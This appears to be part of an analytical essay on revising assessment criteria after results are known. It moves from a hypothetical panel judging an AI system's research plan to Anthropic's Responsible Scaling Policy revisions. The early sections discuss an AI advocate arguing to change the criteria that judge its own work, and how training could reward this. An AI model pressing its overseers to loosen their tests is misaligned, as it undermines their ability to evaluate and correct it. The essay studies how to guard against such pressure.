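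The condition about how bidders would have prepared is a useful test for the panel. If authors had known that repeated runs could replace a second family of models, some would have spent their pilot budgets on repeated runs. Accepting the AI system's plan under the new criterion would therefore be unfair to them, even if that criterion is better.

Cancelling also has weaknesses. The authority has read the bids, so it could write the new criteria to favour one of them, or cancel because it dislikes the likely winner. All the bidders have to redo their work. A bidder who is about to lose has a strong incentive to look for faults, because cancellation would give it another chance.

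### Advocates with many later cases

Prospective application works best against an advocate who cares only about the present case. A bank that uses the same loan agreement thousands of times might accept losing one lawsuit to get a more favourable rule. Supporters of prospective overruling therefore expect such organisations to keep challenging bad rules, but these organisations have the same reason to challenge good ones.

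Suppose that an acceptance is worth *v* to the advocate, and that the new criterion would turn a rejection into an acceptance in a share *q* of its later cases. Each case counts for *δ* times as much as the one before, because the panel may change the criterion again or stop using the advocate. Over *n* later cases, the revision is then worth

*G* = *qv*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δⁿ*) = *qvδ*(1 − *δⁿ*) / (1 − *δ*).

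Let *v* be 1, *q* be 20% and *δ* be 0.99. The table compares a prospective revision with one that also rescues the present plan:

| Later cases | Gain from a prospective revision | Gain if it also rescues the present plan | Share of the gain that prospective application removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 100 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 5% |

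Applying new criteria only to later cases removes most of the advocate's gain from the revision if there is one later case, but almost none if there are a hundred. With a hundred later cases, the advocate gains more than twelve times as much from the revision as it would from winning the present case.

A company may judge an AI system's work thousands of times, which puts the system in the bottom row. Whether it responds to that incentive probably depends on its training. If its developers reward it for each plan based only on that plan's verdict, an argument that changes only later verdicts brings it no reward. If they reward it for the number of plans accepted over a year, the argument increases its reward. The system wouldn't have to scheme for this to matter, since training strengthens whatever behavior has led to reward.

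The panel can reduce the gain by making the new criterion expire unless outside reviewers confirm it. If it expires after ten cases, an unconfirmed revision is worth only 1.9 to the advocate, however many cases follow.

The panel also has to decide what counts as a later case. If the AI system can withdraw its plan and resubmit it the next morning, the rule offers no protection. Requiring a new pilot experiment would be a sensible minimum.

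### Verdicts that nobody can undo

Making the advocate wait is reasonable if it can try again later. A panel that rejects a good plan by mistake may delay some useful research by a few months. But a patient who can't get a drug because of a faulty criterion may die before the new one takes effect, and Linkletter could not recover the years he spent in prison.

The old criterion may also be too lenient. Suppose a company has promised to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, if the model passes a set of safety tests. The day before publication, someone shows that one of the tests misses a dangerous ability. Under a strictly prospective rule, the model still passes, and people make copies that nobody can recall. The company should instead apply the better test to this model before publishing the weights.

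The company should postpone the decision until somebody has checked the argument. If it can't postpone, it should apply the stricter test immediately. A rival could abuse this by inventing objections, but a needless delay usually does less harm than an irreversible mistake. Loosening a test on the same day would be much harder to justify. A company that changes its policy shortly before a release should expect people to ask whether it tightened the test or loosened it.

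### Rescoring past cases

Applying a new criterion to past cases is defensible when the judges can rescore all of them the same way and someone can independently check the fault in the old criterion. An exam board that finds a wrong answer in its marking key should mark all the papers again, and Epoch AI's rescoring of models on the corrected FrontierMath followed the same principle. Whoever argued for the change then can't choose which cases benefit, and may even lose by it. The independent check also keeps the change from depending on how persuasively they argued.

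The judges need a sound criterion, and they need to apply it consistently. Consistency alone is not enough, because a panel could rescore every past plan by a bad criterion that an advocate had talked it into. If the panel instead corrects a real fault only for the author who complained, it leaves everyone else with verdicts that it knows to be unsound.

Rescoring has to include the plans that passed, or it becomes another audit of only the failures. It also requires evidence from the earlier cases, and missing evidence was part of the difficulty in *Linkletter*. The panel's old files probably contain few repeated runs, because nobody had asked for them. The panel might have to rerun dozens of pilots to treat the earlier plans fairly.

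Reliance matters more in some settings than in others. Correcting a benchmark score rarely hurts anyone badly, whereas an author who has won computing time may have hired people and started work. As a compromise, *Griffith* suggests applying the new rule to every open case and leaving the finished ones alone. Ireland's Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Murphy v Attorney General*, when it struck down some tax provisions but limited refunds to taxpayers who had already filed claims. Beswick points out that such a line encourages people to file claims just in case. A panel could discourage this by counting only the plans it received before anyone raised the objection.

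Advance notice would help too. Cardozo noted that the railway and its customer both knew that approved rates were provisional, so neither could claim to be surprised by a refund. A panel could announce at the start of the year that it will rescore all of that year's plans if it finds a fault in a criterion.

### The panel's four options

If the panel keeps its fourth criterion, the plan fails and nothing else changes. This is the right decision until someone checks why the method failed on the second family. But it becomes harder to defend if the panel never investigates, because later plans may fail for the same bad reason.

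The panel shouldn't change the criterion for this case, although the plan would pass if it did. Nobody has confirmed the fault, the panel can't rescore the earlier plans that failed the same test, and the only plan to benefit would be the one whose author asked for the change.

Voiding the evaluation leaves the plan with no verdict. That would be fair, though a lot of work, if a confirmed fault had affected many plans in the same round. When only one plan is in dispute and no fault has been confirmed, voiding mainly gives the AI system a second attempt. If the panel did void the evaluation, people who hadn't seen the plan should write the new criteria.

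If the panel changes the criterion only for later cases, this plan fails under the old wording, and repeated runs replace the second family from the next plan onwards. This is the best of the four options, but only after outside engineers have confirmed the fault, because the AI system will submit many more plans and would gain from a bad change every time. After the change, the system could submit this plan again with a new pilot. A good plan would be delayed by a few weeks, and the panel would judge it on results that nobody had seen when the panel settled the criterion.

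## When the assessed party can rewrite the criteria

The AI system could argue against the panel's fourth criterion, but only the panel could change it. An AI company that sets safety criteria for its own models has no such separation. It decides what its models must pass, judges whether they have passed, and can rewrite the test if they haven't. It also wants to release the model, so it has a reason to lower the standard even if no one argues for doing so.

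Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* on catastrophic risks from AI in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that 11 others have followed.

### The original promise

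The policy began as a set of *if-then commitments*. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would need.

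In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to wait if safeguards weren't ready in time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic hoped that this commitment would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage other companies to make similar promises.

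### Who may change the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, sets out how the company may amend it:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change.
2. The board approves it "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company.
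3. Anthropic publishes the new version "prior to or on its effective date".
4. It records the differences from the previous version in a change log.

This revision follows a set procedure that rules out secret amendments. But the board only has to consult the trust and doesn't need its agreement. Even a right of approval might not let the trust block a change, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic can also publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

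The officer who proposes changes also approves decisions to develop or release models and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. The procedure doesn't require him to show that the old criterion was flawed and doesn't stop him from proposing a change just before a release.

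### Eight revisions

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests early |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
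| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from recommendations to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research again |

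Not every revision loosened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust more power. But version 2.0 left much more to the company's judgement. Anthropic's reason was that "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", which is the usual argument against criteria set beforehand. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* agrees that the right safeguards are hard to specify in advance. But it objects that vaguer criteria make the decision process more important, and that this process amounted to little more than the chief executive and the officer deciding. It calls for strong outside auditing instead.

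Vague criteria also make it hard to tell when a company has revised them. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy listed five sample tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic replaced the tasks without amending the policy, and later acknowledged that on one reading it should have done so first. It believed the new tasks were a better test, and they may have been.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

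On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

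The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt complained in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements. He welcomed the protections themselves, but pointed out that the standard no longer covered theft by any employee with access to the systems that process a model's weights, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees had that access.

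Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses depends on many people using a model without safeguards. A *universal jailbreak*, which gets past the safeguards on almost any request, is more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees could steal a model anyway. For the other threat, automated AI research, the main worry was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

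These are proper reasons, because they concern the purpose of the standard and a security expert could check them, but they aren't conclusive. Theft can be less likely than a jailbreak and still be likely enough to matter, and one thief who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names protecting the weights from theft as one of the standard's two aims, and employees with access to the weights are well placed to steal them.

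The timing makes it hard to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. If Anthropic already met the old standard, the change made no difference to the release, and saying so would have answered most of the criticism. If it didn't, the change lowered the standard in time for the model to meet it. The change log doesn't show which happened. In Anthropic's favour, it has applied stricter safeguards as a precaution when it wasn't sure a model had crossed a threshold.

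Anthropic made a less noticed change about seven weeks before the release. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In version 2.1, it dropped this promise on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct levels. That may be true, but dropping the promise also allowed Anthropic to release its first ASL-3 model without having defined the tests for ASL-4.

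### What version 3.0 gave up

The revision of February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and has a second, more demanding list for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped its commitment to pause. Security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves became a recommendation to the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

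Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't make AI safe by stopping. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It also found the old thresholds unexpectedly hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the research organisation RAND had judged in a report that the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

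Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have defeated the point of the policy. The decision counts in Anthropic's favour, since outsiders would have found such a change much harder to notice.

The difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities is a fault in the old criteria, so fixing it could count as error correction. The argument about competitors is different, because the old policy's test was whether Anthropic's own models were acceptably safe, and a rival's recklessness doesn't make them any safer. Under Version 3.0, the test is in effect whether the world is better off if Anthropic continues. That may be a better test, but adopting it replaces the old one rather than correcting it. Every leading company could also make the same argument by pointing to the others.

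Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept its promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an exception for reckless competitors, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, which they think was the best choice. They also report an argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause. Their main worries are that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself and that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

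### Breaking a promise openly

Critics' strongest objection is that other people had relied on the promise. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic for questioning when the company would pause, saying that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. Changing the policy later can't undo the choices those people and governments had already made.

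Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and Anthropic's policy is comparable because the pressure it most needed to withstand, competition, was foreseeable in 2023. For Holton, an expected temptation is no reason to reconsider. Anthropic's best reply is that it had learned something new about the world. Sam Bowman, who works there, said the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026.

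Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy at any cost. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, believes version 3.0 is an improvement, but admits that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

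Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for its honesty: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." He especially prefers this to silently changing the policy just before a release. But he also thinks Anthropic should lose trust for breaking them, and that readers should treat its new "commitments" as statements of intent.

He is right about openness. People who know that a promise has been dropped can stop relying on it, press for a law, or take a job elsewhere. But openness doesn't make the new criteria better, and here it came rather late. The public had no early warning of the new policy, while Thomas says that staff could take part in early discussion of such a policy by January 2025 and that many had seen drafts similar to the final version at least three months before it came out.

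Even after Anthropic dropped the commitment, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would postpone training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no safety incident prompted it. Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its serious detriment. Six weeks is a real setback when rivals are only a few months apart, but it doesn't show what the company would do if safety required a year's delay.

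### Exceptions written in advance

A company can also specify in advance when it may loosen its criteria. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund describe how version 2.0 broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

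OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

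That last condition is valuable because such clauses can trigger each other. Suppose that two companies both score 10 for their safeguards, and the first wrongly concludes that the second has fallen to 6. If the first then drops to 6, the second can cite that real drop and do the same, so both end up at 6 because of a mistake. If each company has to stay at least a point above its rival, the first can fall only to 7 and the second only to 8. Anthropic's clause had no such requirement.

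These exceptions weaken the commitment from the start, but often by less than it seems. Anthropic's board could already amend any part of the policy, so the clause gave the company no new power. It disclosed one circumstance in which the company might use its existing power. A change made under such a clause is more legitimate than one made without warning, if readers knew about the clause and someone outside the company can check that its conditions have been met.

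The clause can't justify version 3.0, because Anthropic didn't rely on it. The company wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz adds that the old exception read as a measure for emergencies only, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else does.

The exceptions in Version 3.0 work in the opposite direction. Anthropic starts from the weaker list and promises to do more in certain circumstances. For example, if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether such a condition applies. That uncertainty was a reason to keep strict safeguards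 under the old clause, but now it lets the company carry on.

### A threshold that Anthropic was approaching

A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes in large part from AI doing the research.

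Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, a doubled rate would make them 9 × 9 = 81 times better in a year.

The July revision settled a harder case. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 9. AI has then doubled the rate relative to what it would have been, since two years at a factor of 3 also give 9, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, because the threshold should detect self-reinforcing acceleration. That reason fits the stated purpose, so the change looks like a correction. It also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it when the threshold was already close.

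How close Anthropic came to the threshold is disputed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

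On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the July revision was meant to delay this admission, it did not delay it for long. The admission also fits the argument that companies are more candid when candour burdens them less, because the strictest security at this threshold is now only a recommendation. But a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so one filing is weak evidence for that argument.

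UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another revision to its criteria, meant to keep humans in control of model development. Anthropic would be writing the new criteria after deciding that it had already crossed the threshold they apply to.

### The revisions against the three safeguards

| Revision | Recorded | Reviewed by unexposed people | Applied only to later cases |
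|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | Mostly met | Not met under the published rules | Not met |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Partly met | Not met under the published rules | Met in form, but public documents can't settle whether an existing model benefited |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Mostly met | Not met under the published rules | Public documents can't settle this |

Anthropic does best at recording changes to its policy. The log entry for version 2.2 gives the old rule, the new rule and the reasons, and the entry for version 3.4 explains five changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on recent changes to the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and dates of goals the company has completed or meaningfully modified.

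The biggest revision has one of the shortest entries. In the log, the company describes version 3.0 only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post, where it explains its reasoning at length but never mentions a pause. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the rewrite's biggest change. None of the three log entries shows whether any model would have received a different verdict under the old wording, which is the information a full deviation record would need most.

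When a policy covers only one company, reviewers can't be prevented from knowing whom a revision favours. But Anthropic could still ask outside experts a neutral question, such as whether a standard for protecting model weights should cover employees with access to them, before sharing its own answer. The amendment rules don't require this. The policy's outside reviewers assess risk reports, and a yearly audit checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Board discussions are private, so the directors may have taken independent advice without the public knowing.

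METR's work shows that outsiders can review a company's data. METR doesn't accept payment, though NDTV reports that AI companies give it access to their models. But it checked whether Anthropic had met the threshold, not whether Anthropic should have redefined it, and the company's redactions limited what METR could publish.

Version 2.2 fails the test of prospective application because Anthropic applied it to a model it released eight days later. Version 3.0 does better because Anthropic rewrote the policy before declaring that it had reached the higher thresholds. But Anthropic also said some models had come so close to the old thresholds that it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. Prospective application also does little to restrain a company with many more models to release.

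Anthropic could easily fix part of this problem by judging any model already in training under the old criteria, unless the new ones are stricter. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the original standard on insiders. If Anthropic thought that standard was mistaken, it could have published the results under both versions and let outside security experts decide which version should count.
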